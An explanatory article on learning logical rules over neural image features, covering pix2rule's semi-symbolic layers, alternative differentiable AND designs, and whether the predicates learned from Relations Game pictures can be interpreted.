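# Learning logical rules over neural image features: can the learned predicates be read and checked?

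## What is a rule layer over image features, and what would reading it involve?

A rule layer is a trainable layer of a neural network whose weights a person can translate into logical rules after training. An ordinary image classifier, such as a convolutional network, turns a picture into lists of numbers and then into a label, through many multiplications and additions that mean nothing to a reader. With a rule layer at the end of the network, the last part of this computation becomes a logical rule, such as "this label applies if the first and second conditions hold and the third does not."

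The conditions in a rule can be hard to interpret when the inputs are images. In a table that people filled in, each condition is a column with a heading, but with pixels the network has to learn the conditions along with the rule, and the training data may contain only pictures and labels. The network can end up with a short, legible rule about properties that nobody can identify. Readers can easily overlook this problem because the rule itself is easy to read.

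Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort networks that carry their own explanation into five families. Two of these are rule-based networks, which have logical rules in their architecture, and concept-based networks, which compute with properties that people recognise, such as a shape or a colour. The alternative to all five is post-hoc explanation, where a separate program is used to explain a finished network. Ji and colleagues say these programs often need a lot of computation and don't reliably capture what the network does. A network with a rule layer over image features is rule-based, but one has to check whether it is also concept-based.

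### The vocabulary of rules

The terms come from logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces most of them using examples about four people and Lego.

A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of objects. `enjoys_lego` is a property of one person; `left_of` would be a relation between two things. An atom is a predicate applied to something, as in `enjoys_lego(alice)`. An atom may also contain a variable, by convention a capital letter, which stands for any object: `enjoys_lego(A)`. Put a particular object in place of every variable and the atom is ground, so that one can ask whether it is true. A rule joins a conclusion to a list of conditions:

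```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys it is happy.

Conditions in a rule can be negated, as in Cropper and Dumančić's example `happy :- sunny, not weekday`. In logic programming, `not` means failure to prove, so `weekday` counts as false unless some fact or rule establishes it. Adding the fact `weekday` therefore removes the conclusion `happy`, whereas in ordinary deduction new premises never invalidate earlier conclusions.

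Two rules with the same conclusion act as an "or". If we add `happy :- rich` to the rule about sunshine, a person is happy if (it is sunny and not a weekday) or (they are rich). An OR of ANDs like this is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). Any true-or-false function of a finite list of true-or-false inputs can be written in DNF, though the formula may be very long. A network with an AND layer followed by an OR layer has this structure.

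An answer set program is a collection of rules like these, with a precise definition of what they jointly allow. Its answer sets are the self-consistent collections of atoms that the rules support. The fact `sunny` and the rule `happy :- sunny, not weekday` have exactly one answer set, containing `sunny` and `happy`. The pair `tea :- not coffee` and `coffee :- not tea` has two, one with `tea` and one with `coffee`. The single rule `tea :- not tea` has none. Solvers compute answer sets automatically, so someone who has extracted the rules from a rule layer can give them to a solver, along with the truth values of the atoms for one picture, and get a label without running the layer.

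Inductive logic programming is the business of learning rules from examples. A task has three parts: background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E⁺* and negative examples *E⁻*. The learner looks for a set of rules *H* such that *B* and *H* together entail every example in *E⁺* and none in *E⁻*. Suppose Alice and Bob build Lego, Alice and Claire enjoy it, Dave does neither, and only Alice is happy. The rule `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A)` wrongly makes Bob happy. The rule `happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A)` does the same for Claire. Requiring both conditions gets all four people right. (With real data, which contain errors, most systems settle for as many positive and as few negative examples as they can manage.)

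In this example people supplied every predicate in advance. Predicate invention drops that restriction. By the definition in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021), a learned program contains an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that occurs in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) illustrates this with even numbers. The learner starts with `zero` and with `succ`, which links each number to the next one, and makes up `succ2` for numbers two apart:

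```
succ2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
even(X)    :- zero(X).
even(X)    :- even(Y), succ2(Y,X).
```

Even if the learner had called the predicate `p17` instead of giving it a helpful name, a reader would still have worked out its meaning from the line that defines it, because that line uses only predicates the reader already knows. A predicate that a network learns from pixels is also invented, in the sense that nobody supplied it, but its definition is a row of weights rather than a line of familiar predicates.

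### One picture, from pixels to label

The Relations Game is a family of small image puzzles that Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019) designed in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* to test how networks learn relations. Each picture shows objects on a three-by-three grid. One of the relations, "between", holds when three objects lie in a line and the outer two have the same shape, orientation and colour, as with a blue cross between two matching red Ts. The network learns only from the picture and the label "true" or "false".

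*pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) describes one pipeline for this task. The input is a picture 12 pixels wide and 12 high, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional layer applies 32 filters to each patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and the patches coincide with the nine squares of the grid. A filter is a small learned pattern of weights that yields one number per patch, larger when the patch fits the pattern better. Each patch becomes a list of 32 numbers, and the system adds four for its position, making 36.

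Six of the nine patches in this picture are empty, so a selection step scores the patches and keeps three, ideally the ones that contain shapes. After this step, the red T on the left is an "object", meaning a list of 36 numbers.

Next come the predicate values. For a relation between two objects *X* and *Y*, the network computes

binary(*X*, *Y*, *j*) = tanh(**W**ⱼ[*X*, *Y*, *X* − *Y*] + *b*ⱼ)

The formula joins the numbers for *X*, the numbers for *Y* and the differences between them into a list of 108 numbers. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the total into the range from −1 (false) to 1 (true). The index *j* identifies the relation. A similar formula, with one object instead of two, gives the properties. Cingillioglu and Russo allow 8 properties and 16 relations. Three objects make six ordered pairs, so the picture is now represented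 by 3 × 8 + 6 × 16 = 120 truth values.

The rule layer works on these. It assigns the objects to the variables in every possible order and combines the truth values under each assignment with AND. It keeps the best result, since a rule applies if some assignment of objects satisfies it, and then joins the alternatives with OR to produce the label. If the label is wrong, training adjusts the weights in the rule layer, the relations, the selection step and the filters. Nobody tells the network what relation number 6 should be. It is defined entirely by 108 weights and a constant, applied to the output of learned filters.

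*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept extractor" for the part of such a system that turns an image into predicate values, and "inference layer" for the part that infers a label from those values. In most of the systems the paper discusses, people write the rules and the network learns only the concepts, whereas in pix2rule the network learns both.

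### The same rule with names and with numbers

If a person wrote the rule for "between", it might look like this:

```
between :- same_shape(X,Y), same_colour(X,Y), not adjacent(X,Y).
```

We assume that every picture has three shapes in a line and that `same_shape` also requires the same orientation. Only the outer two shapes are not adjacent, so `not adjacent(X,Y)` picks them out. For the red T, the blue cross and the other red T, the rule is satisfied when `X` and `Y` are the two Ts, because they match in shape and colour and are not adjacent. If one T were green, `same_colour` would fail for that pair and no other pair would satisfy the rule, so the label would be false.

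A network that has learned its own relations would deliver something more like this, in the notation of Cingillioglu and Russo and with arbitrary numbers:

```
between :- binary(X,Y,6), binary(X,Y,2), not binary(X,Y,9).
```

Both rules have the same logical form, with three atoms over the same two variables and the last atom negated. A solver handles them the same way, because the truth of the conclusion depends on which atoms are true, not on their names. If `binary(X,Y,6)` is true of the same pairs as `same_shape`, and the other two atoms also match their counterparts, the two rules agree on every picture. But a person can tell what the model is comparing only from the rule that uses names like `same_shape`.

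Even though the rule labels every picture correctly, we can't conclude that one of relations 6 and 2 is shape and the other is colour. If relation 9 is kept as adjacency, each of the following four ways to fill in the other two relations also gives the correct label for every picture.

| `binary(X,Y,6)` is true when | `binary(X,Y,2)` is true when |
|---|---|
| the shapes match | the colours match |
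| the colours match | the shapes match |
| both shape and colour match | always |
| shape or colour matches, or both do | both match or both differ |

In the last row, a pair that matches only in colour passes relation 6 but fails relation 2, a pair that differs in everything passes relation 2 but fails relation 6, and only a full match passes both. The rule is therefore short and correct, even though neither relation is one a person would think to name. Unless training favours the first row, a network may well learn the last one, or something messier.

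The problem is not limited to one system. When nobody has defined the relations in advance, the method in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) first produces rules with placeholders such as `p1` and looks for names afterwards. Even when people supply the names beforehand, a predicate may not match its name. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model whose `red_light` predicate also responds to pedestrians, which goes unnoticed because the car should stop for either. They call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut.

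### What a reader would have to establish

Reading such a network means finding out whether the extracted rule reproduces the network's behavior, what each predicate detects, and whether it detects the same thing in new images.

A rule is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's output. Trained weights are fractional, but a logical rule can only include an atom, negate it or leave it out. Extracting a rule therefore means rounding the weights, which can change the output. In principle, faithfulness is simple to check by running the network and the rule on the same pictures and counting how often they agree. This doesn't require knowing what relation 6 is.

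Finding out what relation 6 detects requires evidence from outside the logic, and the choice of pictures matters a good deal. Shanahan and colleagues made sure that the negative examples in the Relations Game include pairs with the same colour but different shapes, and pairs with the same shape but different colours, as often as pairs that differ in both. If nearly all the negative pairs differed in both, a relation that compared only colour would score almost perfectly. Testing it on those same pictures would hardly distinguish it from a relation that also compared shape.

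Even a correct description of a learned relation may hold only for the images it was based on. The training objects in the Relations Game are pentominoes, shapes made of five small squares, in 37 variants and 25 uniform colours. Shanahan and colleagues reserve two other sets for testing, one of hexominoes, which have six squares and unfamiliar colours, and one of striped squares. Suppose one relation compares the average colour of two patches and another compares their brightest pixels. The two would always agree on uniformly coloured pentominoes, so "same colour" would be a fair name for either. But if two striped squares shared the lighter stripe and differed in the darker one, their brightest pixels would match and their average colours would not, so the name would no longer fit both relations.

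These questions have separate answers in practice. A rule can match its network on every picture even when nobody knows what any of its predicates mean. An investigator may also know that relation 2 compares colours but have a rule that no longer matches the network because of rounding.

Ji and colleagues list detecting errors and biases, debugging, and building trust among the uses of interpretable networks. Their example for trust is mammography, where models can match pathologists in accuracy, but clinicians need to see diagnostic features they can interpret before they will rely on the result.

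A bias is easier to find when the predicates have names. If the rule for "between" contained `same_colour` but not `same_shape`, anyone could see that the model doesn't use shape, whereas a rule with relation 2 but not relation 6 would show only that some relation is missing. Names also help with correction, because a person who can tell what an atom means can object to it. Marconato and colleagues count the chance to give such feedback among the benefits of these models. With a numbered atom, a person can still proceed by trial and error, deleting it and seeing which labels change.

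Knowing what a predicate detects matters more when a model is judged before use. Verification methods can establish whether a model satisfies a stated constraint, such as Marconato and colleagues' example that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. But this constraint is about the symbol `pedestrian`. If the predicate behind that symbol misses people in dark clothing, the vehicle does not stop for them, even though the proof is still valid.

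## How can a layer of trainable weights act as a logical rule?

Ordinary logic uses only true and false, but the predicate values a network computes from an image start out somewhere in between. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using the gradient (the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights) to find the direction that reduces the error. A rule layer therefore needs versions of AND and OR that accept in-between values, match ordinary logic when every input is fully true or false, and pass a usable gradient back to the image filters.

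### Why multiplying truth values trains badly

The obvious way to compute a logical AND is to multiply the inputs. If false is 0 and true is 1, the product is 1 when every input is true and 0 when any input is false. But early in training, many inputs are near 0.5. With twenty inputs at 0.5, the derivative of the product with respect to any one input is the product of the other nineteen, about 0.000002, so almost no gradient reaches the convolutional layers that produced the inputs. Cingillioglu and Russo say they avoid products in pix2rule because of this vanishing gradient.

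The signal is also too weak when both inputs to an AND are small. For inputs *a* and *b*, the derivative of *ab* with respect to *a* is *b*, so small inputs give small derivatives. As *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out, the AND is clearly false in this case and should produce a strong correction. Splitting a long AND into several short ones doesn't help, because the effect compounds when products are nested, according to *sLTN* (2026).

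Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, has two other standard ANDs. One takes the minimum of the inputs. With twenty inputs at 0.5, the result is still 0.5, but only the smallest input receives any gradient. The other, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds up the *n* inputs, subtracts *n* − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that this AND's gradient is nonzero whenever the sum exceeds *n* − 1. Twenty inputs must average more than 0.95 to meet that condition. At 0.5 each, the gradient is zero.

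Logarithms keep the gradient of a product from vanishing when a single long AND is the last step of the network and the error depends on the logarithm of its output. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so its derivative with respect to an input at 0.5 is 2, however many inputs there are. *logLTN* (2023) describes an earlier system that used this method for "for all" statements. That system mixed ordinary values with logarithms, so it couldn't handle an OR of two such statements, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a DNF. *logLTN* aims to remove this restriction by using logarithms throughout.

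### A weighted sum that acts as AND or OR

The semi-symbolic layer of Cingillioglu and Russo adds its inputs instead of multiplying them. False is −1, true is 1, and each unit of the layer computes

*y* = tanh(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*), with *b* = δ(max|*w*ᵢ| − Σ|*w*ᵢ|)

This is an ordinary neural network layer except for the constant *b*, the bias. A network normally learns its biases freely, but here the weights and the number δ determine the bias. The designer chooses the final value of δ, which is 1 for AND and −1 for OR.

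An atom with a positive weight appears in the rule unchanged, and an atom with a negative weight appears negated. Either form is called a literal, and it adds |*w*ᵢ| to the sum when it is true and subtracts |*w*ᵢ| when it is false. A weight of zero leaves the atom out of the rule.

To see where the bias comes from, suppose there are *n* weights, all of size *w*. If every literal holds, the sum is *nw*. If one of them fails, its contribution goes from *w* to −*w*, so the sum falls by 2*w*. An AND should be positive in the first case and negative in the second, and we can make the two results equally far from zero:

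*nw* + *b* = *z*
*nw* − 2*w* + *b* = −*z*

Adding the equations gives *b* = *w* − *nw*, which equals max|*w*ᵢ| − Σ|*w*ᵢ| when all the weights are equal. Subtracting them gives *z* = *w*. For OR, the sum is −*nw* when every literal fails and −*nw* + 2*w* when exactly one holds. The same steps then give *b* = *nw* − *w*.

The derivation in the appendix to *pix2rule* appears to contain a slip. When an input changes from true to false, the sum should fall by 2|*w*ᵢ|, but the derivation lowers it by |*w*ᵢ|, which is the drop when an input changes from true to 0, the value for "unknown". This gives a bias of |*w*ᵢ|/2 − Σ|*w*ᵢ|. Cingillioglu and Russo then replace |*w*ᵢ|/2 with max|*w*ᵢ| on the grounds that real weights are not equal, but this doesn't account for the missing factor of two. The published formula is still correct, and their code uses it.

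If a unit has weights of 6, −6 and 6 on atoms *a*, *b* and *c*, then as an AND it should mean "*a* and not *b* and *c*". The weights' absolute values have a maximum of 6 and a sum of 18, so the bias is 6 − 18 = −12 for AND and 18 − 6 = +12 for OR.

| Literals that hold | Weighted sum | AND, before tanh | OR, before tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| two | 6 | −6 | 18 |
| one | −6 | −18 | 6 |
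| none | −18 | −30 | −6 |

Since tanh(6) is about 0.99999, every output in the table is true or false for practical purposes.

During training the weights are not equal, so the unit may not compute an AND. When every literal holds, the value before tanh is max|*w*ᵢ|, and each failing literal lowers it by 2|*w*ᵢ|. The output becomes false only when the absolute weights of the failing literals add up to more than half the largest absolute weight. With weights of 6, 2 and 2, the bias is −4. If only the second literal fails, the value is 2, which counts as true. If the second and third both fail, it is −2, which counts as false. This unit therefore computes "the first, and at least one of the other two" rather than an AND of all three. Thresholding restores a true AND by giving the remaining weights the same size (its effect on the labels is discussed later).

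### Why the bias has to grow slowly

With this formula, the gradient can still vanish when δ = 1. If twenty inputs are at 0, the midpoint of the new scale, and every weight is 1, the bias is −19. The slope of the tanh curve there is about 10⁻¹⁶, far worse than with the product. With δ = 0.01, the bias is −0.19 and the slope is 0.96. Cingillioglu and Russo therefore start δ near zero, where the unit is practically an ordinary neuron, and increase its magnitude during training.

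The weighted-sum column in the table shows how the unit with weights 6, −6 and 6 behaves at δ = 0, where its output is true when at least two of the three literals hold. At δ = 1, all three must hold, and at δ = −1, one is enough. At δ = 0.5, exactly two true literals give an output of 0, which is neither true nor false.

For images, Cingillioglu and Russo start δ at 0.01 and repeatedly multiply it by 1.1, reaching 1 after about 48 increases. For graph puzzles whose inputs are already exactly −1 or 1, they start at 0.1. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) also increase δ from 0.1 to 1 in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*.

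A network may learn a solution that works when the layer acts as a vote but fails when it acts as a logical rule. When Cingillioglu and Russo trained on only 100 pictures, accuracy dipped slightly around the time δ approached 1. They suggest that an overfitted model almost has to relearn the task under the stricter meaning. The dip was smaller with more pictures and nearly absent on the graph puzzles. In a recursive version of the model, which applies its rules twice so that conclusions can serve as conditions, some runs collapsed at this point and did not recover.

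### From single units to a DNF

A neural DNF model is a semi-symbolic AND layer followed by a semi-symbolic OR layer. Consider two rules for a label *t*:

```
t :- a, not b.
t :- c.
```

The AND unit for `a, not b` has weights 6, −6 and 0 on *a*, *b* and *c*, and a bias of −6. A second AND unit has weights 0, 0 and 6. Because only one of its weights is nonzero, its bias is zero and it passes on the value of *c*. The OR unit has a weight of 6 on each AND unit and a bias of +6. If *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false, both AND units output −1, and the OR unit computes −6 − 6 + 6 = −6, or false. If *b* becomes false, the first AND unit switches to 1 and the OR unit computes 6 − 6 + 6 = 6, or true.

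Training can also give the OR unit a negative weight, which negates a whole conjunction. A plain DNF doesn't allow this, so the written program needs an extra atom to stand for the conjunction. For example, one program that Cingillioglu and Russo extracted contains the line `t :- not c4t`, where `c4t` is defined on another line.

These layers can learn long conjunctions when the input atoms are given. In the medium version of the graph puzzles, the target rules contain 37 atoms on average. The neural DNF model reached a median test accuracy of 1.00 on noise-free data, even before its weights were rounded.

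Choosing exactly one class out of many requires an additional layer during training. A standard classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, whereas a rule's conclusion is true whenever its own score is above zero. Baugh and colleagues give the example of scores of −2, 1.5 and 3, where the third class is correct. The usual training loss is small because the third class gets 81% of the probability, but the second and third classes both score above zero, so both are true as logical conclusions. To prevent this, they add a fixed AND layer on top, with a weight of −6 from each class to the output of every other class, which encodes the rule that a class holds if no other class does. If two classes are true, every output of this layer is false, so training pushes the network towards making exactly one class true. They remove the layer after training.

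### Other ways to build the AND

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, put the weights on whole rules instead of on atoms. Their system, differentiable inductive logic programming, generates every candidate rule that fits a template supplied by a person. Each rule has exactly two atoms in its body. Two rules define each predicate, so the system keeps a weight for every pair of candidates. It turns the weights into probabilities, applies all the pairs, and averages their conclusions by probability. A program can then be read off easily by keeping the rules with a probability above 0.1, a cut-off that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. On error-free data, runs that didn't get stuck ended with all the probability on one choice, so the probabilities didn't need rounding.

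Evans and Grefenstette use the product as their AND, which causes no trouble with two atoms. Two inputs at 0.5 give 0.25, with a derivative of 0.5 for each input. They compared the product with the minimum and the Łukasiewicz AND on 20 symbolic tasks, and the product did consistently better. This doesn't contradict the case against long products. Splitting a rule with twenty atoms into pairs would take eighteen helper predicates, and multiplying through the chain would shrink the value as much as one long product. The rules also cannot contain negation, and the weights take up a lot of memory. If each of two templates produced 100 candidates, a single predicate would need 10,000 weights.

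Reimann and Schwung (2019), in *Neural Logic Rule Layers*, raise each input to a learned power between 0 and 1 and multiply the results. A power of 0 turns the input into 1, which removes it from the rule, and a power of 1 includes it fully. The layer computes this as the exponential of a weighted sum of logarithms, but the output is still a product, so twenty fully included inputs at 0.5 again give about 0.000001. A separate gate handles negation by mixing *x* with 1 − *x*. When the gate is halfway, the mixture is 0.5 whatever *x* is, so no gradient reaches *x*. Another gate chooses between AND and OR. The computation required by their OR formula grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they also build versions that use only AND and negation.

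Reimann and Schwung tested these layers on ten functions of just two inputs. The best network scored 98% overall, but on exclusive or ("one or the other but not both"), even the best network at each size scored no more than 88%. We can infer little from these results about long rules and nothing about images.

A layer can also stay close to the Łukasiewicz AND. Gao and colleagues, whose system names its predicates after training, force the weights into each unit to be positive and add up to one. The unit subtracts a fixed bias *d* from the weighted average of its inputs, replaces a negative result with 0, and divides by 1 − *d*. With three equally weighted atoms and *d* = 0.5, the output is 1 if all three are true, but still 0.33 if one is false. Setting *d* to 2/3 lowers the 0.33 to 0 and makes the unit exactly the Łukasiewicz AND of three inputs, which also means its gradient is zero wherever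 its output is 0. For twenty equally weighted atoms, *d* would have to be 0.95. Because the weights add up to one, each can be read as an atom's share, which helps in extracting rules. Gao and colleagues multiply the weight matrices of successive layers and include in the rule every atom whose share in the result exceeds a threshold.

A softened minimum avoids both the shrinking product and the dead zone. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses a weighted average of the inputs in which smaller values count for more. With twenty inputs at 0.5, the output is 0.5 and each input receives a gradient of 0.05, about 26,000 times its gradient under the product. A sharpness setting brings the average closer to the true minimum, though Sharifi and colleagues warn that high values can make training unstable. Each atom has three probabilities, for appearing unnegated, appearing negated and not appearing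 at all.

| Design | How it computes AND | How it negates | How a person reads the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingillioglu and Russo | weighted sum with a fixed bias, then tanh | sign of the weight | atoms with nonzero weight after rounding |
| Evans and Grefenstette | product of two atoms | no negation | whole rules with probability above 0.1 |
| Reimann and Schwung | product of inputs raised to learned powers | separate gate | powers and gates close to 0 or 1 |
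| Gao and colleagues | weighted average above a fixed bias | no negative weights | atoms with a large enough share |
| Sharifi and colleagues | average weighted towards the smallest input | one of three options per atom | most probable option for each atom |

Cingillioglu and Russo's design represents negation most simply and needs no rule template. But its weights are not probabilities or shares, so their sizes are harder to interpret before rounding.

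### Rules with variables

So far the inputs have been fixed atoms. For a rule with variables, such as "between", pix2rule tries every assignment of objects to variables and keeps the best result.

The hand-written rule for "between" has a weight of 6 on `same_shape(X,Y)`, 6 on `same_colour(X,Y)` and −6 on `adjacent(X,Y)`, with a bias of −12. The picture again shows a red T, a blue cross and another red T in a row.

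| X and Y | Same shape | Same colour | Adjacent | AND, before tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two Ts | 1 | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| left T and cross | −1 | −1 | 1 | −30 |
| right T and cross | −1 | −1 | 1 | −30 |

Swapping `X` and `Y` gives the same numbers because all three relations are symmetric. Each AND unit applies the same weights to every assignment and takes the highest of its scores. Here that is 6, so the conjunction is true. If one T were green, the two Ts would score −6 and the maximum would be negative.

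The layer always assigns different objects to different variables, but a logic solver could assign the same T to both `X` and `Y`. The rule would then hold for every picture, since a T matches itself and is not adjacent to itself. Cingillioglu and Russo therefore add conditions such as `X != Y` when they write the rules out for a solver.

The maximum has the same weakness as the minimum discussed above. Only the highest-scoring assignment receives a gradient, so if an AND unit scores the wrong pair of objects highest early in training, the update adjusts the predicates for that pair and not for the right one.

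Trying every assignment also takes a lot of computation as the number of objects or variables grows. With *n* objects and *v* variables, there are *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *v* + 1) assignments. More variables mean more atoms in the rule as well. With the 8 properties and 16 relations in pix2rule, each AND unit has 8*v* + 16*v*(*v* − 1) inputs per assignment.

| Objects | Variables | Assignments | Inputs per assignment | Total per AND unit and picture |
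|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 120 | 720 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 224 | 5,376 |
| 9 | 3 | 504 | 120 | 60,480 |
| 9 | 4 | 3,024 | 224 | 677,376 |
| 20 | 4 | 116,280 | 224 | 26,046,720 |

A graphics processor can evaluate the assignments in parallel, which saves time but not memory. To limit memory use, pix2rule keeps only two to four of the nine patches, a number fixed in advance for each task. When Cingillioglu and Russo trained one model on all the tasks together, it had to keep four patches, so for pictures with fewer shapes it filled the spare places with empty patches.

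The number of combinations grows similarly in Evans and Grefenstette's system. For each possible conclusion, the system tries every object in place of each variable that appears only in the rule's body. With 20 objects, a conclusion about two objects has 400 possible versions. One such variable raises this to 8,000 combinations per candidate rule, and two raise it to 160,000. Because memory is limited, the system allows predicates to have at most two arguments.

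Gao and colleagues sample objects instead of trying them all, which takes much less computation. They take the values of the variables in the conclusion from labelled examples and fill the remaining variables with randomly chosen objects. A random choice will often miss the object that makes the rule true, so when the conclusion relates `X` to `Y` and there is one further variable, they pick an object already connected to both. This only works well if the rule links `X` to `Y` through a third object.

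## What happened when rules and predicates were learned together from pixels?

Cingillioglu and Russo trained pix2rule to learn objects, relations and rules together from small pictures labelled true or false. The trained network labelled new pictures almost perfectly on most tasks. From one successful run they extracted a single short rule that was right 97% of the time, but they couldn't work out what the most important relation in it detects. Cingillioglu's doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Logic-based Inference* (2022), describes the experiment in more detail and adds a second predicate that was just as hard to interpret.

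### Four picture puzzles

Cingillioglu and Russo used four tasks from the Relations Game. In "same", the label is true if two objects match in shape, orientation and colour. In "between", the outer two of three objects in a line have to match. In "occurs", the single object in the top row has to appear again among the three in the bottom row. "XOccurs" also requires the other two bottom objects to be different. A fifth dataset mixes the four tasks and includes the task of each picture as an input to the network. Half the pictures are positive, so guessing scores about 0.5.

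The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pictures of pentominoes, and the test sets had new pentominoes, hexominoes and striped squares. The original pictures were 36 pixels wide, but each block of a shape covered nine identical pixels, so shrinking the pictures to 12 pixels wide lost no information. The filters then fit the squares of the grid exactly. This spares the network from having to find where one object ends and the next begins, which is a hard part of vision.

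To select objects, the network scores each of the nine patches and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. It then subtracts 100 from the chosen patch's score, which makes picking it again very unlikely, and repeats until it has enough objects. Early in training, each pick is a blend of several patches. Cingillioglu and Russo gradually sharpen the choice until each pick is practically a single patch.

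Cingillioglu and Russo tried several versions of the rule layer. The basic version has one neural DNF model. The hidden-layer version (DNF-h) adds a second neural DNF model before it, which invents 14 predicates, covering 2 statements about the whole image, 4 properties and 8 relations. The recursive version has 7 invented predicates, which carry conclusions from the first pass to the second. Any of these versions can have an extra output that reconstructs the image from the selected objects, which they hoped would push the network to record shape, colour and position.

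### Accuracy before and after thresholding

The pix2rule paper compared its model with PrediNet, the network for which Shanahan and colleagues designed the Relations Game. PrediNet has 32 "heads", each of which picks out two objects. For each of 16 relations, a head turns each object into a single number and subtracts one number from the other. Ordinary neural network layers then turn all the differences and the objects' positions into a label, so PrediNet has explicit relations but no rules.

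The table shows accuracy on hexominoes, which none of the networks had seen in training. Each cell gives the median over five runs with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 training pictures.

| Task | PrediNet | pix2rule with hidden layer | The same, after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Between | 0.66 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
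| Occurs | 0.57 / 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.79 / 0.96 |
| XOccurs | 0.50 / 0.58 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.51 / 0.51 |
| All four mixed | 0.85 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.92 |

Before thresholding, pix2rule mostly needs fewer pictures than the other network. The accuracy gap is largest on "between" with 100 pictures and on XOccurs with 1,000. With 5,000 pictures, the two networks are never more than three points apart. Accuracy on striped squares is similar. Cingillioglu suggests this is because the tasks only require judging whether objects match, so a network that compares patches doesn't need to recognise any particular shape.

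The effect of thresholding varies widely by task. With 5,000 pictures, the score on "between" falls from 0.99 to 0.98, while the score on XOccurs falls from 0.96 to 0.51, which is chance. Cingillioglu observes that the hidden-layer version reliably stayed above chance only if it had scored at least 0.99 before thresholding. Even then the score could drop sharply, as it did with 1,000 pictures of the mixed tasks, from 0.99 to 0.55. These scores are medians, and Cingillioglu notes that some runs succeeded even where the median was low.

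### The rule from one successful run

For a closer look, Cingillioglu and Russo chose a run of the version that repaints the picture but has no hidden layer, trained on 1,000 pictures of "between". They chose it because it had done well, both before and after thresholding. Its OR unit could have combined eight conjunctions, but only one survived, which gives a single rule:

```
between :- unary(X,4), binary(Y,Z,6),
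           binary(Z,Y,5), binary(Z,Y,14),
           not unary(Y,6), not binary(Y,Z,9),
           not binary(Z,Y,9), not binary(Z,Y,3).
```

The full version also requires `X`, `Y` and `Z` to be different objects. Out of 120 possible atoms, the rule uses eight. It scores 0.97 on pentominoes and hexominoes and 0.87 on stripes, according to Cingillioglu, who describes it as the first result he knew of in which a network learned rules and their predicates together from images. (Another passage in the thesis gives 0.97 for all three sets.)

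At this stage the rule is exact, but the relation values that go into it are still fractions. Cingillioglu and Russo rounded these values to true or false and gave them, with the rule, to clingo, an answer set solver. Clingo labelled about 58 of a batch of 64 pictures correctly (91%). With such a small batch, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 81% and 96%, but the test confirms that the rule works outside the network.

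All six of the rule's relation atoms compare `Y` with `Z`, while `X` has to pass only one test of its own. One would expect this form if `Y` and `Z` are the outer objects and `X` is the middle one, whose appearance doesn't matter.

To find the most important atom, Cingillioglu and Russo deleted each one in turn and measured accuracy on the same batch. Deleting relation 6 caused the biggest drop, 18 percentage points, or about 12 of the 64 pictures. Since deleting a condition can only make a rule apply more often, the new mistakes must all be negative pictures that the rule now accepts. If half the batch was negative, relation 6 alone was excluding roughly a third of the negatives.

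They then plotted pairs of image patches for which relation 6 was true and pairs for which it was false. (They write it as `binary(X,Y,6)` and the rule has `binary(Y,Z,6)`, but these are the same relation because the letters are placeholders.) They saw no pattern that matched shape, colour or position.

### What relation 6 could have meant

Cingillioglu and Russo's failure to find a meaning for relation 6 is weak evidence that it has no describable meaning. The evidence comes from one relation in one run, and they searched for a meaning by looking at pictures. The published plot shows six pairs, three true and three false. They may have looked at more, but six pairs are compatible with a great many meanings.

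There is also a mathematical reason why the most obvious candidates were bound to fail. Each relation in pix2rule is a weighted sum of the numbers for the two objects, followed by tanh. Before tanh, the value is therefore a score for the first object, plus a score for the second, plus a constant:

*s*(*X*, *Y*) = *f*(*X*) + *g*(*Y*) + *b*

Suppose such a relation meant "same colour". Take two positions on the grid, and put a red or a green T in each. The value would have to be positive for red–red and green–green, and negative for red–green and green–red. But the two matching pairs add up to

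*f*(red) + *g*(red) + *f*(green) + *g*(green) + 2*b*

and so do the two mismatched pairs. The same total can't be both positive and negative, so no single relation in pix2rule can mean "same colour", and the same argument rules out "same shape". The hand-written rule for "between", with its `same_shape` and `same_colour`, is not something this network could have learned atom by atom.

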